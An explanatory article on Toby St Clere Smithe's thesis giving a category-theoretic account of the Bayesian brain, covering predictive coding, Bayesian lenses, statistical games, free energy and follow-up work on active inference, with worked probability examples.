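# Toby St Clere Smithe's thesis "Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain"

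## What the thesis sets out to do, and the ideas it starts from

*Mathematical foundations for a compositional account of the Bayesian brain* is Toby St Clere Smithe's doctoral thesis, completed at the University of Oxford in 2023. The "Bayesian brain" is the hypothesis that much of what a brain does is approximate Bayesian inference. On this view, the brain holds probabilistic beliefs about the hidden causes of its sensations and revises them as new sensations arrive. A "compositional" account derives what a whole does from what its parts do and how they join. St Clere Smithe uses category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how things connect, and tries to state exactly how a brain that infers could consist of smaller parts that infer.

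St Clere Smithe wrote the thesis for a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in Experimental Psychology. It is unusual for that field because its three hundred pages are largely definitions, propositions and proofs. He had a full draft in December 2022, but shortly before submitting it he saw that he could much improve his treatment of statistical games, the part of the theory that scores how well an approximate inference does. He then had to revise the treatment of predictive coding too and use heavier mathematics, but he judged the result worth the delay. The last revision on the preprint server arXiv dates from December 2023.

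### Why a neuroscientist turned to category theory

The project began with the cognitive map, the brain's internal representation of how its surroundings are structured. St Clere Smithe did some conventional work on it with Simon Stringer, simulating how place cells and head-direction cells develop. These are neurons that fire when an animal is in a certain spot or faces a certain way. They published the study in 2022, but he left it out of the thesis for lack of room.

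St Clere Smithe was held up because the field had no exact way to relate different models of the cognitive map. Some use the language of approximate inference, some use that of reinforcement learning (learning from reward), and some try to combine the two. In his talk *Compositional Active Inference* at the Topos Institute, a research centre for applied category theory, St Clere Smithe (2021) said he was dissatisfied with the mathematical structure of computational neuroscience. He wanted to know how models fit together, how research groups could translate each other's ideas, and how everyone could stop reinventing the same concepts. Category theory seemed to him to be the common language he was missing.

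There was also a more practical grievance, about the equations of predictive coding, and it takes a little background.

### Predictive coding, free energy and active inference

Predictive coding is the theory that each higher region in a hierarchy of neural circuits predicts the activity of the region below it, and the lower region sends back the prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and its actual input. The higher region then adjusts. One attraction of the theory is that when a prediction is good, sending the error takes far less signalling than sending the raw input. Most data compression relies on the same principle. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which relates this family of theories to a theory of consciousness, dates the formal link between predictive coding and the Bayesian brain to 2003, when approximate inference on a quantity called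 free energy was shown to yield predictive coding's error terms.

Free energy is the surprise of an observation plus a penalty for how far the brain's approximate conclusion is from the one Bayes' rule prescribes. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the brain's model gave the observation, so less probable observations are more surprising. Computing surprise directly requires summing over every possible hidden cause, which is usually infeasible, but a system can compute free energy without knowing either the surprise or the penalty. The penalty is a relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

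The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, started as a theory of the brain. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) summarizes it as the claim that the brain seeks to minimize surprise. The principle has since become broader. In *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Millidge, Seth and Buckley describe it as applying to any self-organizing system that can be separated statistically from its environment and that keeps itself in a steady state away from equilibrium. According to the principle, any such system can be construed as minimizing free energy and so as inferring the hidden state of its environment.

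In active inference, an agent can lower its free energy either by changing its beliefs or by acting on the world so that its predictions come true. The theory treats both as approximate Bayesian inference. St Clere Smithe gives homeostasis as a simple example. Suppose a creature can sense the ambient temperature and move about, and its prior belief puts nearly all the probability on temperatures it can survive. Minimizing free energy will then make it move to a place where the temperature is in that range. The strong prior takes the place of the goal or preference used in other theories.

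To apply these ideas, a researcher writes down a statistical model of the world that the brain is assumed to use, derives the equations of motion of a neural circuit from it, simulates the circuit, and compares the result with data. The models are often hierarchical, and their equations are obviously modular. If a quantity $\mathcal{F}_i$ governs the dynamics of level $i$, then $\mathcal{F}_i + \mathcal{F}_{i+1}$ governs the dynamics of two adjacent levels together. Yet researchers typically derive the whole system from scratch for every new model. St Clere Smithe cites seven papers that do so and regards the effort as redundant. He argues that nobody would have needed to repeat it if the field had used a compositional formalism from the start.

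He also writes that the free energy literature's claims to universality have so far been "quite informally specified", and that this has led to confusion and to charges of unfalsifiability. On the confusion, he cites *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), and the reply by Friston and colleagues. On unfalsifiability, he cites papers by Evert Boonstra and Heleen Slagter, by Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright, and by Daniel Williams.

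Defenders accept part of this criticism. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) compares the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics. Nobody can falsify Hamilton's principle as mathematics, and it won't teach anyone to throw a ball, but one can use it to calculate where a given ball will go. On this view, only an application of the free energy principle to a particular class of phenomena can be false. But applications are very flexible, as *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* explains. They use different generative models, approximations and neural implementations, and some of their assumptions are there only for convenience.

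A categorical treatment could plausibly help with the principle's looseness, though it can't make the bare principle testable. Anyone who uses the treatment has to state which model, approximation and dynamics went into a prediction. St Clere Smithe also hopes to make precise the question of whether every dynamical system of the right type performs approximate inference, but he leaves the answer to future work.

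### Channels and Bayes' rule

The thesis builds on ordinary probability theory but uses more careful notation than usual. A channel $c$ from $X$ to $Y$, also called a Markov kernel, is a conditional probability distribution. For each input $x$, it gives a distribution over outputs, written $c(y|x)$. A prior $\pi$, which the thesis calls a state, is the distribution someone assigns to a channel's inputs before an observation. A generative model consists of a prior and one or more channels that describe how hidden causes produce observations.

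Take a listener beside a hedge. The hidden cause is whether there is a cat behind it, and the observation is a rustle or silence. Let the channel give a rustle with probability 0.9 if there is a cat and 0.1 if there isn't, and let the listener's prior for a cat be 0.2. The model's prediction averages over the causes:

$$(c \bullet \pi)(y) = \sum_x c(y|x)\,\pi(x)$$

which comes to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 for a rustle.

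Two channels join in the same way. If $d$ leads from $Y$ to a third set $Z$, the composite sums out the variable in the middle:

$$(d \bullet c)(z|x) = \sum_y d(z|y)\,c(y|x)$$

Suppose the listener hears a real rustle half the time and never imagines one. The composite channel from cat to "heard something" then gives a probability of 0.45 with a cat and 0.05 without, and the rustle no longer appears in the description. For finite sets, composing channels is matrix multiplication.

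Bayes' rule turns a channel round. Given the prior, the Bayesian inversion of $c$ is the channel from $Y$ back to $X$ defined by

$$c^\dagger_\pi(x|y) = \frac{c(y|x)\,\pi(x)}{(c \bullet \pi)(y)}$$

After a rustle, the probability of a cat is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. A listener who started with a prior of 0.5 would arrive at 0.9 from the same rustle and the same channel. A channel therefore has one inverse for each prior, so the thesis writes $\pi$ into the symbol. The textbook form of the rule, written with just $P(A)$ and $P(B)$, doesn't show whose beliefs these are. St Clere Smithe also distinguishes the inversion from the Bayesian update, which people often confuse. The inversion is the whole backward channel, a procedure that accepts any observation, and the update is the distribution it returns for one particular observation.

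The formula fails when the model gives an observation probability zero. The thesis therefore defines an inversion more generally as any channel that satisfies the equation without the division, $c(y|x)\,\pi(x) = c^\dagger_\pi(x|y)\,(c \bullet \pi)(y)$, and assumes for simplicity that every observation has nonzero probability. Hedges and Dylan Braithwaite had already worked out a tidier alternative, in which the inversion is defined only for observations with nonzero probability under the model. St Clere Smithe says he would have preferred this approach had the general theory of such restrictions been more settled.

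### Categories, functors and the central claim

Neuroscientists and statisticians draw many graphs, with circles for neurons or events and lines for connections. A graph alone has no rule for combining the lines. If one line shows that B depends on A and another that C depends on B, the graph doesn't show how C depends on A. A category includes such a rule. It consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule that joins any two arrows lying end to end into a third. The grouping must not matter when three or more arrows are joined, and each object must have an identity arrow that changes nothing when joined to another. Sets and the functions between them form a category. So do sets and the channels between them, where the joining rule is to sum over the middle variable and the identity is the channel that returns its input with certainty. A stranger example has a single object and the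 natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on as its arrows, which are joined by addition, with 0 as the identity.

A functor translates one category into another. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and translating two arrows and then joining them gives the same result as joining them first and then translating. For instance, a traffic light is a small machine that changes over time, and a functor from the number category can describe it completely. The functor sends the category's single object to the set of colours the light can show, and each number $n$ to the function "advance the light $n$ steps". This is a functor because advancing two steps and then three is the same as advancing five, and advancing zero steps leaves the light unchanged.

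In that example the numbers are only notation for instructions, and the functor interprets them in terms of something that changes. This is functorial semantics, which William Lawvere introduced in 1963. One category supplies the syntax, and a functor maps its expressions to their meanings in another. St Clere Smithe hopes this approach can replace David Marr's three levels of explanation (computation, algorithm and implementation), which neuroscience students learn as part of their methodology. He objects that the levels are defined only informally and that the relationship between them is unclear.

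The central claim of the thesis is that predictive coding is a functor from statistical models, which serve as syntax, to dynamical systems, which serve as semantics. If that is right, a modeller can turn each piece of a model into a circuit separately and wire the circuits together, and a machine can do the derivations that are now done by hand. The worked cases use models with Gaussian noise, as the predictive coding literature mostly does.

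Chapter 2 introduces the category theory, and chapter 3 adds tools for placing processes side by side and wiring neural circuits together. Chapter 4 shows how to invert a many-stage model by combining the inversions of its stages, using pairs of forward and backward channels called Bayesian lenses. Since real systems only approximate these inversions, chapter 5 attaches losses to the lenses, which makes them statistical games. Chapter 6 introduces the dynamical systems, including cilia, which control lenses. Chapter 7 connects the statistical games to the dynamical systems through functors called approximate inference doctrines, and chapter 8 lays out a programme of further research.

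### What is new, and what is missing

St Clere Smithe counts as his main contribution the treatment of predictive coding circuits as functorial semantics, along with the statistical games, the Bayesian lenses and the proof that Bayesian updates compose. He believes several other parts are also new: his general definition of open dynamical systems (systems that take inputs and emit outputs), the cilia, copy-composition (a way of joining channels), and an algebra for wiring up neural circuits described by their firing rates. Others had applied category theory to biology and cognitive science before him, and Robert Rosen did so as early as 1958. In his view, this earlier work used isolated concepts, stayed abstract, and had little connection to the mathematics that working scientists use.

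Much of the material had already appeared in separate talks and papers. *Active Inference and Compositional Cybernetics* (2020), a talk St Clere Smithe gave to a seminar at MIT, was a slower version of the one he gave at the 2020 Applied Category Theory conference. It already contained the proof about updates, but the dynamical half was less developed. He still only conjectured that systems which perceive and act form a category, and one slide carries the note "I haven't proved this totally makes sense yet". Further papers followed at the 2021 and 2022 conferences, and the rebuilt account of statistical games went to the 2023 conference. The work on lenses also came out as *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference*, by Braithwaite, Hedges and St Clere Smithe (2023).

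In the abstract, St Clere Smithe promises only "some first steps" towards a compositional account of active inference, and he says in the introduction that the thesis does not reach a completely general formulation. It fully formalizes only the perceptual side, predictive coding. He expects many neuroscientists to want more biological detail, since he works mostly at Marr's computational level. The thesis reports no new simulations or experiments.

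## How inference in stages is joined, and how its errors add up

Most models of perception have several stages. A hidden cause has an effect, which has a further effect, and the brain observes only the last. Bayes' rule inverts one channel at a time, so a compositional theory needs a way to join the inversions of successive channels. In *Mathematical foundations for a compositional account of the Bayesian brain*, St Clere Smithe joins them with Bayesian lenses. He then allows the inversions to be approximate, as they would be in any real brain, and works out how the errors of the individual inversions relate to the error of the combined inversion.

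For example, let $x = 1$ if it rained overnight, $y = 1$ if the lawn is wet, and $z = 1$ if the light on a moisture sensor in the lawn is on, with each variable 0 otherwise. The prior probability of rain is 0.5. The lawn is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.2 otherwise, since somebody may have watered it. The light is on with probability 0.8 if the lawn is wet and 0.1 if it is dry. Someone indoors can see that the light is on but can't see the lawn, and wants to know whether it rained.

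### Bayesian lenses

A Bayesian lens pairs a forward channel $c$ from $X$ to $Y$, such as the one from rain to lawn, with a backward part $c^\dagger$, which takes a prior $\pi$ on $X$ and returns a channel from $Y$ back to $X$. The lens is exact if, for every prior, $c^\dagger$ returns the Bayesian inversion of $c$ with respect to that prior, and approximate otherwise. Braithwaite and colleagues regard it as a feature that the definition doesn't require exactness, because the same category can then include approximate inference.

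The name "lens" comes from computer science, where a lens is a pair of functions, one that reads a field from a database record and one that writes a new value into that field. The writing function needs the old record as well as the new value, much as Bayesian inversion needs the prior as well as the observation.

Now take a second lens, with forward channel $d$ from $Y$ to $Z$. The forward channels join as usual, by summing over $y$. Going backwards, each stage needs a prior on its own inputs, and the modeller has only $\pi$, which is a prior on $X$. The composite lens therefore pushes $\pi$ through $c$ to get a prior on $Y$, inverts $d$ with that, and then inverts $c$ with $\pi$ itself. Its backward channel is

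$$c^\dagger_\pi \bullet d^\dagger_{c \bullet \pi}$$

where the channel on the right acts first.

In the example, pushing the prior forward gives a wet lawn a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The probability that the light is on is then 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.485. Inverting $d$ gives a probability of 0.44 / 0.485 = 0.9072 that the lawn is wet, given that the light is on. Inverting $c$ gives a probability of rain of 0.8182 if the lawn is wet and 0.1111 if it is dry. Averaging these over the two states of the lawn gives rain a probability of 0.9072 × 0.8182 + 0.0928 × 0.1111 = 0.7526.

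The direct calculation leaves out the lawn. The light comes on with probability 0.73 after rain and 0.24 otherwise, so Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.73 / 0.485, which is again 0.7526. The agreement depends on inverting $d$ with the pushed-forward prior. Inverting it as if wet and dry lawns were equally likely would give 0.7396.

### The theorem and where it came from

The agreement is general. Theorem 4.3.14 of the thesis states that when two exact lenses join, the backward part of the result is the Bayesian inversion of the composite channel:

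$$(d \bullet c)^\dagger_\pi = c^\dagger_\pi \bullet d^\dagger_{c \bullet \pi}$$

The equation holds "almost surely", which for finite sets means for every observation that the model considers possible.

For finite sets the proof takes a few lines. The model gives the combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$ the probability $\pi(x)\,c(y|x)\,d(z|y)$. By the definition of inversion, $\pi(x)\,c(y|x)$ equals $c^\dagger_\pi(x|y)\,(c \bullet \pi)(y)$. That leaves the factor $(c \bullet \pi)(y)\,d(z|y)$, which the same definition turns into $d^\dagger_{c \bullet \pi}(y|z)\,(d \bullet c \bullet \pi)(z)$. Hence

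$$\pi(x)\,c(y|x)\,d(z|y) = c^\dagger_\pi(x|y)\,d^\dagger_{c \bullet \pi}(y|z)\,(d \bullet c \bullet \pi)(z)$$

Summing both sides over $y$ gives the defining equation for an inversion of $d \bullet c$. The argument works because $z$ depends on $x$ only through $y$. St Clere Smithe makes the same two substitutions with diagrams, so his proof also covers continuous variables and any other setting where channels can copy and discard information.

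Braithwaite and colleagues call the result a chain rule for Bayesian updating and compare it with the rule behind backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. For a function $f$ followed by $g$, the transposed matrices of derivatives satisfy $J^\top_{g \circ f}(x) = J^\top_f(x)\,J^\top_g(f(x))$. In both rules, the order reverses, and the later stage uses a value that the earlier stage computed on the way forward. This value is $f(x)$ in backpropagation and the prior $c \bullet \pi$ in inference.

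The idea grew out of game theory. At a workshop in Oxford in 2018, St Clere Smithe noticed that predictive coding seemed to have the same abstract structure as open games, which can be joined into larger games. Jules Hedges, a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde who works on open games, conjectured the chain rule in 2019 while talking to him. St Clere Smithe proved it some months later and wrote it up in a preprint, *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020). Optics are a family of two-way structures that includes lenses. St Clere Smithe treats the 2023 paper with Braithwaite and Hedges as the canonical summary.

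St Clere Smithe writes that his preprint was the first to introduce the result, but Hedges says the fact itself was not new. In a 2024 post for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges calls it "extremely folkloric": a few people knew it, but the collaborators couldn't find it written down in any single place. Hedges suspects somebody must have known it by the 1950s. Its use is also somewhat uncertain. The 2023 paper links this kind of process to probabilistic programming languages, in which a programmer describes a random process and the computer infers its likely causes. Hedges had assumed the same, but reports in the post that these languages treat a program as one block.

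### Impossible observations

If the sensor has lost its battery, the light has zero probability of being on under the model. If the light comes on anyway, any answer satisfies the definition of an inversion.

If an intermediate value $y$ is impossible under the model, the inversion of $d$ gives it probability zero after any possible $z$, so an arbitrary choice about how to invert $c$ at $y$ does not affect the result. But if $z$ itself is impossible, a modeller might choose one arbitrary response for the whole chain and others for its stages, and these needn't match. The rule that sends each channel to its exact lens is therefore a functor only almost surely.

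Braithwaite and Hedges (2022), in *Dependent Bayesian Lenses*, remove the arbitrary choices. Their backward channel accepts only observations in the support of the prediction, meaning those with nonzero probability, and returns only causes in the support of the prior. Both supports can change with the prior, so the channel's input and output sets now depend on it. They prove that there is at most one such restricted inversion, so an ordinary functor can pick it out. Braithwaite and colleagues compare the repair to "make illegal states unrepresentable", a maxim among programmers.

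The repair only works in a category where supports exist. They exist for finite sets and Gaussian channels, but the most general version of measure-theoretic probability causes difficulties. The thesis keeps the simpler lenses.

### Correlated causes

The theorem covers stages that follow one another. It doesn't extend to channels that sit side by side, unless their causes are independent.

Suppose two towns each have a 0.5 chance of rain, their weather agrees on 90% of days, and a gauge in each town that is right 90% of the time reports rain. Inverting the two channels separately gives each town a 0.9 probability of rain. Inverting them together gives each town 0.976, because each report also supports the other. The separate inversions lose this correlation because they use only the prior for each town. This matters for a theory of the brain because two senses often report on the same object.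 St Clere Smithe can measure the error from separate inversion using the losses he attaches to lenses, but he doesn't remove it.

### Three laws for databases

Lenses for databases are supposed to obey three laws. Reading a field and writing it straight back should leave the record unchanged (GetPut). Writing a value and then reading the field should return that value (PutGet). Writing twice should have the same effect as doing only the second write (PutPut).

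An exact Bayesian lens obeys GetPut in the sense that if observations are distributed as predicted, updating returns the prior on average. If the lawn is wet 55% of the time, the average updated belief in rain is 0.55 × 0.8182 + 0.45 × 0.1111 = 0.5, the same as the prior.

The other two laws, PutGet and PutPut, fail in general. Suppose someone sees that the lawn is wet and raises the probability of rain to 0.8182. The new belief predicts a wet lawn with probability 0.773, whereas PutGet would require certainty. If a second, independent patch of lawn then turns out to be dry, updating again lowers the probability of rain to 0.36. PutPut would require 0.1111, the answer for someone who had seen only the dry patch. Both laws fail because an update combines the observation with what the observer already believed. An observer with uncertain evidence should not overwrite old beliefs the way a database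 should overwrite old values, and St Clere Smithe regards the mixing as desirable.

### Attaching losses to lenses

Exact inversion usually takes too much computation, so a realistic system uses an approximate backward channel, written $c'$ instead of $c^\dagger$. St Clere Smithe adds a loss function to the lens and calls the two together a statistical game. The loss function assigns a number to each prior and observation, and a lower number means better performance.

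When two games join, their losses combine as follows:

$$L_\pi(z) = L^d_{c \bullet \pi}(z) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim d'_{c \bullet \pi}(z)}\big[L^c_\pi(y)\big]$$

The first term is the loss of $d$ at the actual observation. The loss of $c$ depends on $y$, which is unobserved, so the second term takes the average, written $\mathbb{E}$, of that loss over the values of $y$ given by the approximate inversion of $d$. Each stage can thus calculate its own loss from a prior from one side and a guess from the other.

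St Clere Smithe first used a more complicated definition. In the first two versions of his preprint *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021), the loss depended on a "context", an idea from game theory. A context consisted of the prior and a "continuation", a function that turns the system's distribution of predictions into a distribution of observations. To join two games, he had to build a continuation for the first stage that ran forward through $d$, out to the environment, and back through the approximate inversion of $d$. He later realized that statistical games don't need this, and the thesis replaces the continuation with a single observation. Hedges's 2024 post still describes the older version.

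### Relative entropy and copy-composition

The most obvious loss is the relative entropy of the approximate inversion from the exact one. Suppose that when the light is on, the approximate inversion of $d$ gives a wet lawn a probability of 0.8, where the exact answer is 0.9072. Suppose also that the approximate inversion of $c$ gives rain a probability of 0.7 if the lawn is wet and 0.2 if it is dry, where the exact answers are 0.8182 and 0.1111.

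The relative entropy at $d$ is then 0.053 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At $c$ it is 0.041 if the lawn is wet and 0.033 if it is dry, which averages to 0.039 under the approximate belief about the lawn. By the loss rule, the total for the two stages is 0.053 + 0.039 = 0.092.

Yet the approximate system gives rain a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the relative entropy of this from the exact 0.7526 is only 0.056. The sum of 0.092 measures the error in the joint belief about rain and lawn. The remaining 0.036 is error about the lawn that would persist even if we knew whether it had rained, and it drops out when we sum over $y$. For rain alone, 0.092 is therefore an upper bound that overestimates the error.

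Ordinary composition sums over the middle variable, so relative entropies don't add up under it. St Clere Smithe's solution is copy-composition, which keeps a copy of the middle variable in the output:

$$(d \bullet^2 c)(y, z|x) = d(z|y)\,c(y|x)$$

Discarding $y$ afterwards gives the ordinary composite. With copy-composition, the relative entropies add exactly, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

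Copy-composition requires a more abstract structure than an ordinary category, because joining a channel to an identity channel, which should change nothing, leaves an extra copy behind. The channels instead form a bicategory, which has a second layer of arrows between the arrows, and some of these add or discard copies. St Clere Smithe also has to prove the theorem about Bayesian updates again for channels that keep their middle variables.

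### Free energy

The other two losses are those of maximum likelihood estimation and the free energy. Maximum likelihood estimation uses only the surprise, $-\log (c \bullet \pi)(y)$, so it measures how well the forward channel predicts and does not depend on the backward channel. The free energy is the sum of the surprise and the relative entropy, so it measures both prediction and inference. Machine-learning researchers use it to train variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it.

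Both ingredients contain $(c \bullet \pi)(y)$, the sum over causes that makes them hard to compute, but it cancels in the free energy. Written out for one stage, the free energy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim c'_\pi(y)}\big[\log c'_\pi(x|y) - \log c^\dagger_\pi(x|y)\big] - \log (c \bullet \pi)(y)$$

By Bayes' rule, $\log c^\dagger_\pi(x|y)$ equals $\log c(y|x) + \log \pi(x) - \log (c \bullet \pi)(y)$. Substituting this leaves

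$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim c'_\pi(y)}\big[\log c'_\pi(x|y) - \log c(y|x) - \log \pi(x)\big]$$

which contains only the approximate inversion, the forward channel and the prior. A system knows all three. Lowering the free energy might not lower both ingredients, since one can rise while the other falls further.

St Clere Smithe writes that the free energy is an upper bound on both the surprise and the relative entropy. It always bounds the surprise, but it bounds the relative entropy only when the surprise isn't negative. The surprise is never negative when it is calculated from a probability, but the models in predictive coding mostly use continuous variables, and a probability density can exceed 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak, so the surprise there is about −1.4 and the free energy is lower than the relative entropy.

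### Losses that add exactly and losses that don't

A loss model is a rule that assigns a loss to every lens in some family. It is strict if combining the losses of the parts always gives the loss of the whole. It is lax if there may be a difference, provided that the difference is itself a loss and fits together consistently as more lenses join. Relative entropy is strict, while surprise and free energy are lax. The example gives these values, in nats:

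| Loss | Stage $d$ | Stage $c$, averaged | Sum | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Surprise | 0.724 | 0.638 | 1.362 | 0.724 |
| Free energy | 0.777 | 0.677 | 1.454 | 0.816 |

The free energy of stage $c$ includes the surprise at $y$, as if the lawn were observed, but in the whole chain only the light is observed. The gap of 0.638 between the two free energies is therefore the average surprise at $y$ under the approximate belief about the lawn.

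This gap can affect what a system learns, because the size of the gap depends on the approximate inversion of $d$. If each stage minimizes its own free energy, each arrives at its exact inversion. But if $c$ already has its exact inversion and the system adjusts the inversion of $d$ to minimize the sum, the probability it assigns to a wet lawn is 0.923 instead of the correct 0.907. This is because minimizing the sum shifts probability toward states of the lawn that were already likely under the model.

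Correlated causes produce a similar discrepancy, for which St Clere Smithe derives a formula. For free energy it is the average of

$$\log \frac{\omega_1(x_1)\,\omega_2(x_2)}{\omega(x_1, x_2)}$$

under the separate inversions, where $\omega$ is the joint prior and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the priors for each cause alone. For the two towns, the separate free energies sum to 1.386. The same pair of inversions scores 1.194 against the joint prior, so the correction is −0.192. With independent causes the ratio is 1 and the correction vanishes.

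The free energy still involves an average over the approximate inversion, which can be hard to compute for continuous variables. To derive the equations of a neural circuit from these losses, St Clere Smithe uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces that average with an estimate at a single point. He shows that the result is again a lax loss model.

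## What the thesis leaves open, and how it has been received

In the last chapter of *Mathematical foundations for a compositional account of the Bayesian brain*, St Clere Smithe admits three "evident shortcomings". Copy-composition makes the mathematics clumsier than he would like. The generative models are static, so they describe how a hidden cause produces an observation but not how the cause changes. And he never connects the circuits he derives from statistical models to the more biological firing-rate circuits he wires together earlier in the thesis.

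The research programme that follows is far more ambitious, and includes action, planning, groups of agents, learning the structure of the world, and the universality of the free energy principle. Between 2023 and 2025, St Clere Smithe and his co-authors made progress on some of these problems and corrected part of the thesis.

### Repairs to copy-composition and free energy

In *Copy-composition for probabilistic graphical models*, St Clere Smithe (2024) calls the thesis's construction "largely ad hoc" and derives a better one from Bayesian networks, diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it. The new version tracks the space that holds all the variables. An identity adds nothing to that space, so joining a channel to an identity no longer leaves an extra copy. He shows that factor graphs, which have no arrows, also join by copying, but leaves inference on them to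 future work.

The other repair concerns free energy. In the example of the rain, the lawn and the sensor light, the free energies of the two stages summed to 1.454, while the whole chain had a free energy of only 0.816. St Clere Smithe and Perin (2025), in *AutoBayes*, remove the discrepancy, and write that the thesis's definition of a statistical game lacks the well-behaved composition of their own. In the standard case, the loss of one stage is now

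$$F^c_\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim c'_\pi(y)}\big[-\log c(y|x)\big] - H\big(c'_\pi(y)\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The prior has gone from this formula and become a component with its own loss, $-\log \pi(x)$. The losses then add exactly. In the example, the sensor contributes 0.139, the lawn −0.016 and the prior on rain 0.693, which makes 0.816.

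But a stage that minimizes only its own new loss gets the wrong answer. The sensor's loss no longer contains the prior for the lawn, so minimizing it alone gives a wet lawn a probability of 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.889, as if wet and dry lawns had been equally likely, instead of the correct 0.907. The thesis's losses have the opposite fault, giving wrong answers only when summed. A system usually learns by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change in its parameters alters the loss fastest. Smithe and Perin acknowledge the general problem that the gradients of the parts don't combine into the gradient of the whole. They expect software to supply the missing terms, but leave that software to future work.

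Tull, Kleiner and St Clere Smithe (2023), in *Active Inference in String Diagrams*, had already proved a similar sum rule for finite models. They concluded that an agent can minimize its free energy overall by minimizing it within each part. The lawn example shows that this works only if the minimization within each part also accounts for that part's effect on the others.

### Can the parts learn at the same time?

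Jules Hedges considers this difficulty in the 2024 post for the CyberCat Institute, which emphasizes computation more than neuroscience and uses the older definition of a statistical game, with contexts. Suppose first that the forward channels stay fixed and the system learns only to invert them. The inversion from light to lawn needs a prior for the lawn and some observations of the light. The inversion from lawn to rain also needs guesses about the lawn, which come from the other inversion. Hedges says it is easy to prove that if the system trains the light-to-lawn inversion to convergence before training the other, the result converges to the exact inversion of the whole chain.

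Hedges and St Clere Smithe conjecture that training both inversions at once also works. This case matters more for a theory of the brain than the proven one does, since brain regions presumably don't learn one at a time. The conjecture is plausible because the lawn-to-rain inversion doesn't affect the other, which can therefore settle and provide a stable target. A proof would still have to rule out the lawn-to-rain inversion getting stuck in a poor solution while its target is moving.

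Their second conjecture is that a system that learns its predictions as well as its inversions may fail to reach true beliefs, even in an unchanging environment. Suppose the system revises its forward channel to expect a wet lawn with probability 0.7 instead of 0.55. The correct response to the light then moves from 0.907 to 0.949, so the light-to-lawn inversion has to learn again. Meanwhile, the forward channel is learning from that inversion's guesses, so each can pick up the other's mistakes. The missing gradient terms in *AutoBayes* come from this kind of mutual dependence. A system that included them would at least reduce the loss of the whole model, though it could still end up in a poor solution. Smithe and Perin don't settle either conjecture.

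Hedges hopes that the negative result has a good side, and that these interactions between parts might be responsible for intelligence and creativity. The post ends with what Hedges calls "hot takes". One of them, which the thesis does not claim, is that deep neural networks combining this kind of inference with reinforcement learning are the only plausible route to artificial general intelligence. Hedges adds that none of the collaborators is as optimistic.

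### From perceiving to acting

The thesis formalizes only perception. The simplest way to add action is to treat some predictions as commands, so that the prediction "my arm will rise" makes the arm rise once it reaches the muscles. St Clere Smithe accordingly wants the forward channel to predict the agent's actions along with its sensations. The difficulty is that what an agent can sense depends on what it does. Someone whose eyes are closed receives different inputs from someone whose eyes are open, so a fixed list of possible observations and a fixed list of possible actions won't do. He proposes a forward channel from the hidden causes $X$ to

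$$\sum_{a \in A} S_a$$

which means that it returns an action $a$ together with an observation from $S_a$, the set of observations possible under that action.

In *Structured Active Inference* (2024), St Clere Smithe uses this idea to define an agent as a generative model together with a controller. The model's state changes in response to actions, so the definition, at least, is no longer limited to the static models of the thesis. The controller has a probability distribution over the model's states, a rule for updating it after each observation, and a rule for choosing an action. The definition is also meant to help with cases that active inference has no standard way to describe, such as when a person gets on a bicycle and their possible actions and sensations change. But it appeared in an extended abstract announcing work in progress, and he doesn't derive the controller from losses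 that compose, though he did this for perception in the thesis.

### What is a plan?

In much of the active inference literature, an agent's plan is a prior distribution over courses of action, or policies. Constructing this distribution takes a lot of information, including the agent's goals and how well each possible future would serve them. Smithe calls it "unnecessarily crude" to hide all this in one distribution and asks what type of mathematical object a plan should be.

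Tull and colleagues separate the ingredients. The probability that the agent gives to a policy $p$ is proportional to

$$E(p)\, e^{-F(p) - G(p)}$$

where $E(p)$ is how habitual the policy is, $F(p)$ is the free energy of the agent's present observation under it, and $G(p)$ is its expected free energy. This last quantity is itself a sum of two terms: how uncertain the observations would remain if the agent knew the hidden state, and how far the predicted observations are from the ones it prefers. If two policies are equally habitual and explain the present equally well, but one has an expected free energy that is lower by 1, the agent gives that one a probability of 0.73.

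The formula was already standard, but its usual justification was heuristic. Tull and colleagues start from exact Bayesian inference about which policy would lead to the preferred observations, and derive the formula by approximating several quantities. They leave open how large the resulting error can be. They also cover only finite models, whereas the circuits in the thesis use continuous variables.

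A policy in that formula is a label, but in *Structured Active Inference* it is a sequence of actions, and each action must be possible in the state the previous one produces. A cyclist, for example, can't pedal before mounting. A computer can check this in advance, much as a compiler checks that the parts of a program fit together, and St Clere Smithe presents such checks as a step towards safe artificial agents. He also proposes writing goals as logical formulas and letting an agent pursue a goal only after someone has certified it as safe within stated bounds. Here he cites Safeguarded AI, a programme led by David Dalrymple. Checking that actions fit together doesn't show that they are harmless. Showing that would depend on the logic of goals, which he only sketches.

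### Several agents together

Backward induction is a standard method for finding the best policy in reinforcement learning and game theory. It works out the best last move, then the best move before that, and so on back to the start. It has the same two-way structure as Bayesian inversion. Active inference uses a similar method to score policies, and the scores then enter the prior that the agent updates by inference. St Clere Smithe expects these processes to fit into a single framework with open games, but someone must first formalize them all.

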